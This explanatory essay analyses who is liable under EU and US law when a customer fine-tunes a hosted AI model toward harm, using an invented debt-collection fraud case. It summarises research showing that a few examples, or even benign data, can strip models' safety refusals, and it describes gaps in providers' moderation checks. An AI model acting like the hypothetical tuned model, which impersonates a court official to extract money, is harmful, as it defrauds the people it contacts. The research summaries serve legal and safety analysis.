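# Who is liable when a customer fine-tunes an AI model toward harm: the model provider or the customer?

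## What does a fine-tuning service do, and how does it come to serve harm?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a comparatively small set of examples to change its behavior. A company that wants a chatbot to write in its house style, or to summarize documents in a fixed format, can fine-tune a general language model on samples of that work. In hosted fine-tuning, the company sends its samples to a provider, usually through an API (an interface that lets one company's software call another's). The provider runs the training, and often the finished model as well, so the company doesn't need its own computers or engineers for this. The customer is the company that supplies the samples and decides what the tuned model is for.

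OpenAI launched its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Most of the uses OpenAI describes there are ordinary. The job site Indeed tuned a model to explain its job recommendations, cut the length of its prompts by 80 percent, and went from sending job seekers under a million messages a month to roughly 20 million. Those job seekers dealt with Indeed rather than directly with OpenAI.

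The same arrangement can produce a model that leaves people cheated or injured. The customer chose the data and the purpose, while the provider trained the model and kept it running. To decide which of them should pay, we need to know what each could see and could have changed at every stage.

### One job, from upload to use

The customer first writes a training file. Each line holds a sample conversation containing standing instructions for the model, a user's message, and the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The provider does not help write the examples, but it receives all of them. The customer also picks the base model and the training method. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also lists a few technical settings, such as how many times the training passes through the file.

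Software then scans the file. As of 2025, Microsoft checked for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the scan found too much of any of these, the job failed, and Microsoft told the customer which category was responsible and did not charge for the job. OpenAI also rejects files. One customer posted its rejection message on the company's forum, under the title *Fine-tuning blocked*, and complained that the same file had been accepted for an older model. At this stage the provider can refuse the job with little loss to anyone, but the scan may miss some harmful files.

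The provider's software searches for a change to the model's parameters that makes the customer's sample answers as probable as possible. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as minimizing the sum over all examples of −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ), where s is the standing instructions, u the user's message, a the desired answer, θ the original parameters and Δθ the change. The formula is the same whether the examples are polite refund letters or threats. The provider computes Δθ, but the customer's examples determine its value, so each can later say the other produced the result.

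None of this takes long. One customer posted the log of an OpenAI job under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Validating the files took seven seconds and training took about 47 minutes. Every entry in the log is automatic. OpenAI's system started testing the new model against the company's usage policies only after the model existed, and in this case the system then crashed.

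That test is the provider's second chance to stop the job. OpenAI assesses the tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model, looks for the same four harms as in the training file, and withholds the model if it scores too badly. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, so the evaluation leaves little record of what the company knew. Neither company's list has a category for fraud or for posing as an official. The closest category on OpenAI's list covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, but a model can defraud people without explaining how fraud works. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, but leaves it up to them whether they do.

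If the model passes, the customer of a closed service can use it by name but doesn't get a copy. Qi and colleagues note that the provider keeps the parameters of the tuned version, as it does those of the original. Microsoft charges by the hour to host a deployed model and deletes any deployment with no traffic for 15 days, though the customer can redeploy the underlying model at any time.

The customer then writes the instructions that go with each conversation, decides who talks to the model, connects it to email or a payment page, and chooses what name the public sees. Every message still passes through the provider's machines, so the provider is technically able to log the traffic, look for patterns in it, slow it down or cut it off. Contracts and privacy promises may keep the provider from looking at the traffic, but it can still cut off access, as providers do for ordinary business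 reasons when they retire an old model.

### The same work on one's own machines

A customer can avoid all of this by starting from open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download. It writes the same kind of file and runs the same kind of training on computers that it owns or rents. No provider scans the file or tests the finished model. The original model's maker never learns that the training took place and can't shut off the result, so it has to take any measures against misuse before it releases the weights.

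Some services fall in between. Microsoft sells one form of tuning on its own capacity and another, called managed compute, for which the customer must supply the virtual machines. OpenAI's models are available only in the first. Other services train the model on the provider's computers and then let the customer download it. Such a provider sees the data and can refuse the job, but once the customer downloads the model, the provider is in the same position as the maker of an open-weight model.

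Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Qi and his co-authors, argues that policymakers should worry less about the line between closed and open models, since a fine-tuning API brings the risks of a closed model close to those of an open one. This is well supported as a claim about how a fine-tuned model behaves, but it goes a little too far as a guide to liability. A hosted provider has an account holder it can identify, a file it has received and a service it can withdraw. The maker of a downloaded model has none of these, and a court that asks who could have prevented the harm will care about the difference.

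### Three routes to harm

Some customers intend the harm. Others are careless and upload old records without reading them, or skip the testing. Others take all the precautions normally expected of them and use data that contain nothing objectionable, but fine-tuning still weakens the effect of the model's safety training, the part of its original training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

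In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran the experiments that made this problem widely known, which are relevant to all three routes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public API and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The most important measure is the share of answers graded 5.

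To simulate the malicious customer, they trained each model on a handful of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. With ten such examples, the share of worst-grade answers rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50 percent for Llama-2. Training on OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents and, as far as the researchers could tell, set off none of its defenses. They then wrote ten examples without any toxic content, meant only to make the model obedient. After enough passes through these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-grade answers rose from 0 to 87.3 percent.

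To represent a well-meaning customer, the researchers fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers commonly used to make models more helpful. A single pass through this data made the models somewhat less safe.

| Model and harmless training set | Worst-grade answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
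| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

It is not settled why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that being helpful conflicts with being harmless. The damage also varied by type of harm, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. A provider that tests mainly for violence and hate may therefore miss some of the worst damage.

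The 31.8 percent figure is the share of deliberately harmful requests that the model fully complied with, not the share of customers' conversations that go wrong. According to Stanford HAI, tuning of this sort seems to remove guardrails rather than teach new misconduct, so someone still has to ask the weakened model for something harmful. This matters for assigning blame, because harmless training data may fully explain why a tuned model helps a stranger who asks for malware, but they explain very little if the model follows an elaborate script that only the customer could have wanted.

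Carelessness falls between these. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that tunes a model into a tutor for high school students, trusts the original safety training to survive, and takes no precautions of its own. Another business might train a model on ten years of call-center logs, including those of an employee who bullied callers into paying, and the model will learn from that employee too. Qi and colleagues also found that training Llama-2 on Alpaca more aggressively than the official guidelines recommend generally raised its harm scores. In 2023 OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes through the data, whereas Microsoft now also lets them set the batch size and the learning rate, so a careless customer has more settings to get wrong.

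Both of the 2023 models are now outdated. In 2025, researchers at the software company ServiceNow reported in *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment* that a malicious user could get an uninhibited version of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, for under $100 by training it on 1,000 harmless data points. The weakness had therefore outlasted at least one generation of models and whatever defenses OpenAI had added in the meantime. The result confirms that a training file can look clean and still do harm, but that training was designed to break the model. How often an ordinary customer would do the same to a 2026 model by accident is still unknown, and the best figures on accidents still come from the older models.

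Since 2023, the paper, the policy brief and the follow-up work have made this kind of damage a known risk of the product, so a provider can no longer call it a surprise. Courts generally expect businesses to take precautions against dangers they know about.

### The market in December 2026

OpenAI, which made hosted fine-tuning popular, is phasing out its service. On May 7, 2026, it closed its self-serve platform to organizations that had never used it. In July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, eight days after the deadline for new jobs.

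OpenAI told developers by email that it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer uses now require it (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The company said that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster. The quoted passages don't mention liability, so any claim that it influenced the decision would be a guess.

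As of May 2026, Microsoft's Foundry service still offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and of four open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral's Ministral-3B. In February, Microsoft announced that current customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini beyond the planned end (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft also sells reinforcement fine-tuning for the newer GPT-5, but only to customers it has approved (Microsoft, 2026). In this method, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of from example answers. Customers need approval before they can upload anything, which lets Microsoft check the customer as well as the data.

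A customer of Microsoft can deploy a tuned OpenAI model, copy it to another region within its organization's account, or delete it. None of these moves the parameters out of Microsoft's cloud. It is less clear whether a customer can download an open-weight model tuned there.

According to Sawers, Google still offered tuning of its Gemini models in May, and Amazon still offered tuning of Anthropic's Claude. Both models are closed, so the tuned versions presumably stay with the host. With Amazon, and often with Microsoft, one company makes the model and another runs the tuning service. "Provider" then covers two firms, and the one that can shut off the service may not be the one that did the safety training. Mistral's role is easiest to document in this kind of arrangement, as the maker of a model that Microsoft tunes for its customers.

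Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released a newer kind of service called Tinker in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported that Tinker manages the computers and tunes open-weight models, including very large ones such as Alibaba's Qwen-235B. Customers can take the tuned model with them. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* gives the steps for downloading the tuned weights and running them elsewhere, and the company's *tinker checkpoint* includes a command that uploads them to Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The saved models in its sample listing range from 88 to 306 megabytes, about the size of a short video. Once someone has downloaded a file like that, deleting the copy on Tinker does not stop them from using it.

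The fine-tuning market is losing OpenAI, one of the largest hosts that kept tuned models on their own machines, and has gained a service that gives customers the tuned model. A liability rule that relies on the provider's power to withdraw a model will therefore cover less of the market than it would have in 2024.

### Who pays: four terms and a case

Four ideas from the law of damages recur in any argument about who should pay.

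Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them that care, fell short of it, and caused the loss by doing so. A provider is not negligent if it took reasonable care and was fooled anyway.

Strict liability makes those it covers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Many countries apply some version of it to manufacturers of defective products. Victims can prove their case much more easily under this rule because they don't have to establish what a company's engineers should have done.

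When several wrongdoers cause the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the entire sum from any one of them. That wrongdoer may then try to recover the others' shares. If one wrongdoer has vanished or run out of money, the others bear the loss instead of the victim.

A judgment-proof defendant is one who cannot pay what the court orders. A firm with $5,000 in the bank loses at most $5,000, whether it has done $10,000 of damage or $10 million, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain it. Such firms are common wherever a company is cheap to set up and close. The provider's liability matters so much because of them, since victims would seldom need to seek compensation from anyone else if customers could always pay.

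The debt-collection case is an invented example for testing the rules. A small firm opens an account with a provider that makes its own closed model, runs the tuning service and hosts the results. The firm uploads 3,000 chat transcripts, most of which look like ordinary customer service, with greetings, account numbers, payment plans and apologies for the wait. The file passes the scan, the tuned model passes the tests, and the firm connects it to a messaging service. The model then writes to people as if it were a court official, demanding immediate payment of debts they don't owe. They pay $400,000 before the scheme ends. The firm dissolves and its money is gone, so the victims try to recover their losses from the provider.

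Suppose a court found the firm 90 percent responsible and the provider, for some lapse in its checks, 10 percent. If each wrongdoer owes only its own share, the provider pays $40,000 and the victims can't recover the rest, because the firm no longer exists. Under joint and several liability, the provider pays all $400,000 and has a claim against the defunct firm for $360,000. If the provider did nothing wrong, the victims recover nothing under a negligence rule, but the provider would still have to pay under a strict liability rule that covered it.

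The provider will first argue that a few bad transcripts are hard to find in a large training file. Ten examples were enough to undo a model's safety training in 2023, and ten in a file of 3,000 would be only one in 300. That comparison makes the defense look somewhat stronger than it is, because Qi and colleagues trained on their ten examples alone, and the effect might well be weaker among thousands of ordinary ones. A model that reliably poses as a court official has probably been trained on more than ten examples of it, or else is following instructions that the firm sends with each conversation, which also pass through the provider's machines.

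The case leaves two facts open because several of the rules depend on them. The first is how many of the transcripts would have seemed odd if someone at the provider had read them. The second is whether any victim complained to the provider while the model was still running, and how much of the $400,000 had already been lost by then.

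## Does the customer's fine-tuning end the provider's legal responsibility?

The provider in the debt-collection case can also argue that the model was no longer its own. It sold a general model that wouldn't have posed as a court official, and the firm had it fine-tuned into one that would. If the fine-tuning created a new product, the firm was its maker, and the victims should sue the firm.

Product law treats whoever makes a large enough change to a product, called a substantial modification, as the maker of a new product. Suppose a workshop buys a delivery van, rebuilds it as a mobile kitchen and sells it. If the gas pipes leak, the workshop is liable for the leak, because the van's manufacturer neither chose the pipes nor had a chance to test them. The rule makes sense for a van that has left the factory for good, but it is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the provider's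 computers and that the provider itself retrained.

### Modified products under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

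The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extend this rule to software that people use through the cloud and treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. So a provider can't escape the rule by pointing out that nobody received a copy of its model. The recitals also treat a substantially modified product as a new one that enters the market when it is modified. A model released in 2024 stays under the old law, but a version that a customer tunes in 2027 could fall under the new one.

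Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification by the threshold that product safety law sets for the product in question. If the law sets none, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk.

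Training a general model to pose as a court official changes its purpose and creates a hazard. It is less clear whether the provider foresaw the change. A company that sells fine-tuning expects customers to change how its model behaves, and published accounts of how such changes go wrong have been available since 2023. A more thorough risk assessment by the provider makes it harder to show that a customer's change was unforeseen.

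Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. This gives victims another company to sue, but it does not by itself release the original manufacturer. That manufacturer has a defense under Article 11(1)(c) if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but Article 11(2) removes the defense if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control therefore decides both whether the customer becomes a manufacturer and whether the provider can use this defense for defects that arose later.

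The customer has a defense too. Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier escapes liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The workshop could use this defense if the van's steering failed. It is harder to say what counts as a part of a neural network. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, but the add-on influences every answer. The defense would probably fail for the honest business whose harmless training file weakened the model's refusals, because the experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that its training affected them, even though the business never intended this.

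### Who controls a hosted model

Under Article 4(5) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, or authorizes or consents to someone else making it. A manufacturer also has control if it can supply software updates. Hosted fine-tuning closely fits this definition when the provider made the model, because the provider's computers calculate the new parameters, and the provider stores them and can replace the tuned model or switch it off.

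The provider's best argument is that it never consented to this modification, because its usage policy forbids fraud. It could add that, according to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible. But that recital is about connecting components and services to a product, and a provider that accepts a file, runs the job and sends a bill has done more than make the modification possible. Consent is also irrelevant to whether the provider "performs" the modification. A court could still decide that the customer performs it by choosing the examples, while the provider only operates the equipment, as a print shop operates a press. No court has yet applied the Directive, so the question is open.

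On the more literal reading, the firm in the debt-collection case did not modify the model outside the provider's control. Article 8(2) would therefore not make the firm a manufacturer, although the firm might become one in another way, such as by putting its own name on the product. The provider would remain a manufacturer and could not argue in its defense that the defect arose later. Letting the firm download the tuned model afterwards would not help the provider, because the provider would already have modified the model.

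Legal responsibility is less clear when one company makes the model and another runs the service that fine-tunes it, as with Mistral's models on Microsoft's service. The maker has authorized the fine-tuning if it agreed to offer its model for fine-tuning. The company running the service could itself be a manufacturer because it helped produce the tuned model.

A maker that releases open weights has a much better case. It doesn't perform the fine-tuning or know about it, and it can't make anyone install an update. A claimant could object that an open license expressly permits modification and that permission is consent. This reading seems unlikely to prevail, because it would make the maker liable for every version anyone trained, and Article 8(2) would have little effect on such models. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity,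 but that exemption may not help a company that releases weights as part of its business.

Even a provider that counts as the manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals to the European Union's Product Liability Directive include some misuse in this, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, but one describes foreseeable use as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour." That description doesn't cover fraud, which is unlawful even when it is predictable. However, Article 13 does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. Victims would therefore argue that the model's weak safety training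 was such a vulnerability and that the customer exploited it. This argument is most convincing where fine-tuning on a few examples removes a model's refusals, as ten examples did in 2023.

The rules of proof favor the victims. Once they have made a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the victims need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the recitals, machine learning can make a case this difficult, and a claimant shouldn't have to explain how the AI system works. The provider may rebut the presumption, but a provider that kept only a verdict of "deployable" from its safety tests would have little evidence for doing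 so.

### The loss that the Directive leaves out

None of this recovers the victims' $400,000. Article 6 of the European Union's Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals exclude pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. A victim who became ill from the threats could claim for the illness, since medically recognized psychological harm counts as personal injury. Compensation might then include therapy and lost wages, but probably not the payment to the firm, which resulted from the deception and not from the illness.

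To recover their money, victims need the national law of fraud or negligence. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis of modified AI models, identify one possible route. Germany, the Netherlands and some other countries allow claims for damages when a defendant breaks a statute that protects individuals, and they consider the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, to be such a statute. They cite its aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A court would first have to find that the provider broke the Act, and then that one of these aims covers a fraud victim's savings.

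Otherwise, the victims usually have to prove fault, which Hacker and Holweg expect to be difficult and sometimes impossible where several companies contributed to a model. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, on certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. It would have covered any damage that national fault-based law recognizes, not only injuries and broken property. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

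The withdrawal is again in dispute. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The split does not strictly follow party lines. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the German conservative Axel Voss proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

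Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but had met great reluctance from national governments and expected no agreement. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. They do, but neither compensates the debt-collection victims, because the AI Act fines companies without paying victims and the Product Liability Directive excludes their loss. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, made the point about fines in an interview that Soares cites (Jahangir 2026, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The interview also discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system.

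Reviving the 2022 proposal would not remove that difficulty, because it would make a fault easier to prove without settling whether the provider or the customer had committed it. During the debate, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. The comparison fits a model that fails as sold, but if a customer has fine-tuned the model, the first step is to establish who made the product that failed.

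### One third of the original training

The AI Act also has rules on who becomes responsible for a modified product's safety duties and paperwork. Article 25 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, substantially modifies it, or repurposes a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk use. The original provider then no longer counts as that system's provider under the Act, though it usually has to cooperate with the new one. Demanding payment of debts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 25 would not apply to the debt-collection firm.

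Article 25 does not cover the modification of general-purpose models, the kind that customers usually fine-tune, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. In principle, a customer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

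A common estimate puts the number of operations in training at 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. Suppose that the debt-collection firm's 3,000 transcripts average 1,000 tokens each, that the training passes through them three times, and that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The calculation is:

6 × 100,000,000,000 × (3,000 × 1,000 × 3) = 5.4 × 10^18 operations.

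If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is one third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly 600,000 times what the firm used. The firm would need nearly two billion transcripts of the same length to reach it.

A customer often can't find out or estimate how much computation it took to train the original model. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The firm's fine-tuning job would use about 1/6,000 of even the lower threshold.

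The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the first, largest run may have made up 40 percent of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. But OpenAI did that training itself, and ordinary customers do nothing on this scale.

The test misses harmful tuning because computation measures how much a model was trained, not what it learned. Training on three thousand refund letters takes the same amount of computation as training on three thousand threats of the same length. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little training, as the 2023 experiments showed.

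The threshold is still a reasonable rule for its own purpose, because it spares thousands of small businesses from having to document a model they barely changed. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives good reason not to use it to decide who pays damages, since the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act.

According to a footnote in the European Commission's guidelines, whether the original provider or the customer is modifying the model depends on the case. When the tuning runs through an API, an important factor may be who controls the model's weights, and the host of a closed model controls them. The Commission also treats any further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Together, these passages suggest that a closed model tuned on its maker's own service may still be the maker's model under the AI Act,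 however much computation the customer pays for.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its June vote, the changes simplify the law, keep its main provisions and ban "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of people. The Council gave its final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendments also delayed a core part of the Act, its rules on high-risk systems. The delay postpones many of the duties companies would take on under Article 25, but it doesn't change the boundary between a provider and a customer who modifies a model. The one-third threshold is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act itself.

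### Adding a scan for raised risk

Hacker and Holweg were responding to a draft of the guidelines that already contained the one-third computation threshold. They propose keeping it and adding a second test, so that a customer would become a model's provider if the tuning crosses the threshold or if a "consequence scan" shows that it creates a major risk. The scan is a structured review of whom the modified model could affect and how. It comes from a method that engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

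They considered a stricter rule, which would treat all fine-tuning as substantial until tests showed that the model's risks had not materially changed, but rejected it as too heavy a burden for companies that may lack the staff to run such tests. Under the less demanding scan, tuning a model on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, while tuning it on hate speech would make the customer a provider even if the job took only minutes.

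The debt-collection firm would fail the scan, because anyone who read the transcripts in which the model poses as a court official would see the risk. But the firm itself is supposed to carry out the scan, and it intends the harm. A court could apply the test afterwards and declare the firm the provider of a new model, but by then the firm no longer exists. The proposal works better for a careless but solvent customer, such as the business with the unread call-center logs.

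Scanning the fine-tuning data works less well when the customer does everything normally expected of it. Alpaca and Dolly are harmless instruction datasets that weakened models' safeguards in 2023 research, but a scan of either would show little cause for concern to a reviewer who didn't know that research. Hacker and Holweg recognize that small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model unexpectedly and recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models. Those tests would find the damage, but they bring back much of the burden that the scan was meant to avoid.

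Hacker and Holweg also want anyone who counts as a new provider under the AI Act to count as a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, so that the same change isn't substantial under one law and trivial under the other. They reason that the AI Act should supply the definition because it is the more specific safety law. Their proposal is attractive if courts accept the scan, but if courts adopted only the Commission's one-third threshold, almost no customer would become a manufacturer by fine-tuning. As a fallback for products whose safety rules set no criteria, the Directive's recitals allow a modification to count as substantial if it changes the product's risk profile. That standard is closer to the scan than to the Commission's threshold, and it suits a liability law better.

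### Running the unmodified model

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability between the two companies by running the original model under the same conditions to see whether it produces the harmful output. If it doesn't do so to a statistically significant extent, the modification must be the cause and only the customer is liable. If it does, the original provider is liable. If both the model and the modification contributed, both companies can be jointly and severally liable.

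Here is how the test would work out in the debt-collection case, supposing for the moment that the law covered lost money:

| When someone runs the unmodified model | Who is liable | What the victims can collect |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't pose as an official | The firm | Nothing, since the firm is gone |
| It poses as an official just as readily | The provider | $400,000 |
| It does so sometimes, and the tuning made it worse | Both, jointly and severally | $400,000, all from the provider |

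The experiment replaces an argument about whose model it was with something an expert can measure, and it protects a provider from paying for harmful behavior that only the customer's fine-tuning could have caused. Hacker and Holweg also suggest a voluntary archive of original models, so that the comparison remains possible. This would help because a provider may retire the original model long before the deadline to sue. Under the Directive, victims have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable.

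The phrase "statistically significant" doesn't settle how many failures a provider should have to answer for, however. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worst-grade answers to about six of the 330 harmful requests before the harmful tuning, and to most of them afterwards. One expert could say that the original model essentially refused, which leaves only the customer liable. Another could say that it had a measurable weakness that the customer made worse, which makes both liable. Statistics can show that six failures are more than none, but not which expert is right. In the debt-collection case, the choice between these views could be worth $400,000 to the victims.

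A larger problem is that the experiment tests how the model behaves before anyone tunes it, which is the wrong test for a hosted service. The relevant weakness may be how easily tuning removes the model's refusals, or how little the provider checks before it runs a job. A service can have both weaknesses even if its model behaves perfectly in the experiment. If the provider's scan failed to flag an obviously fraudulent file, both the firm's examples and the provider's decision to train on them caused the harm, but comparing the model before and after tuning reveals only the first cause.

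Hacker and Holweg clear the original provider in several examples of modified models, but they assume in a footnote that the provider no longer has any control over the modified model and that it gave users adequate instructions. The first assumption holds for open weights that a customer trains on its own machines, but not for a hosted model, which the provider can still inspect, restrict and withdraw. Their argument for treating customers as providers also relies partly on the original provider often not knowing about the fine-tuning, but a provider that runs the fine-tuning job itself does know about it.

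Their more general principle, which fits hosted tuning better, is that each company should do whatever is possible, reasonable and appropriate to prevent harm, given its control over the system. They draw partly on the German Autocomplete judgment, in which Google had to act once it learned of defamatory search suggestions. By that principle, a provider that trained the model and went on running it isn't excused just because the experiment shows that the customer's training made the model worse.

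### Altered products and component parts in American law

American product law differs from state to state, but it starts from a similar idea. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a seller is strictly liable if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer need not design a machine whose safety features nobody can get around. But the rule covers changes made after the product leaves the manufacturer's possession and control, so a provider that still hosts the tuned model would have trouble relying on it.

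Other courts give more weight to whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, which recognizes that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), New York's highest court added that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a safety guard, even if the removal defeats a design-defect claim. A warning might help the honest business whose harmless data weakened its model, but it would not have stopped the debt-collection firm.

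The provider could instead describe its model as a component of the firm's product. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes the supplier of a component liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. For example, a company that sells sound valves is not liable for a badly designed boiler unless it helped to design the boiler.

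It is debatable whether running a fine-tuning job counts as substantial participation. According to the official comments on Section 5, neither building a component to the buyer's specifications nor providing technical service or advice is enough on its own. A provider whose automated service trains on whatever file it receives could argue that it does no more than that. A provider whose engineers help the customer choose examples and judge the results looks much more like a co-designer. This part of the rule creates an unfortunate incentive, since a provider has a better defense if it pays less attention to its customers' projects. The victims would answer that the provider did more than supply a part, because it produced and ran the finished model.

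The best-known American ruling on a supplier of this kind is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the underlying model and helped build it into the app. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claim against Google as the manufacturer of a component part, or her claim that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing. The court treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression.

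The ruling shows that a company can't always get such a case dismissed early by arguing that someone else made the app. It does not establish that Google was liable, because the court had to assume at that stage that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Google was also closer to Character.AI than most providers are to their customers, since Character.AI's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google. An ordinary fine-tuning provider would have less history with its customer but would be more involved in training the model.

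A provider would also argue that the firm's fraud was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so independent that it ends the responsibility of anyone who was careless earlier. A deliberate crime often has this effect. The *Restatement (Second)* makes an exception when the likelihood of such a crime is one of the reasons the earlier conduct was negligent. For example, a storage company that leaves its gate open can't escape liability by blaming the thief, because the gate is there to keep thieves out. Fraud is likewise one of the things a provider's checks should prevent. If the provider had a duty to make those checks and neglected it, the firm's crime shouldn't excuse the neglect. But a provider that checked properly and was still deceived wasn't negligent in the first place.

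The victims' biggest obstacle in the United States is again that they lost only money. Section 5 covers harm to persons and property, and negligence law in many states imposes no general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Fraud law covers lost money, but it applies to those who deceive the victim or knowingly help. To hold the provider liable for fraud, the victims would have to prove what the provider knew while the model was still running.

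## How do providers' contracts divide the risk today?

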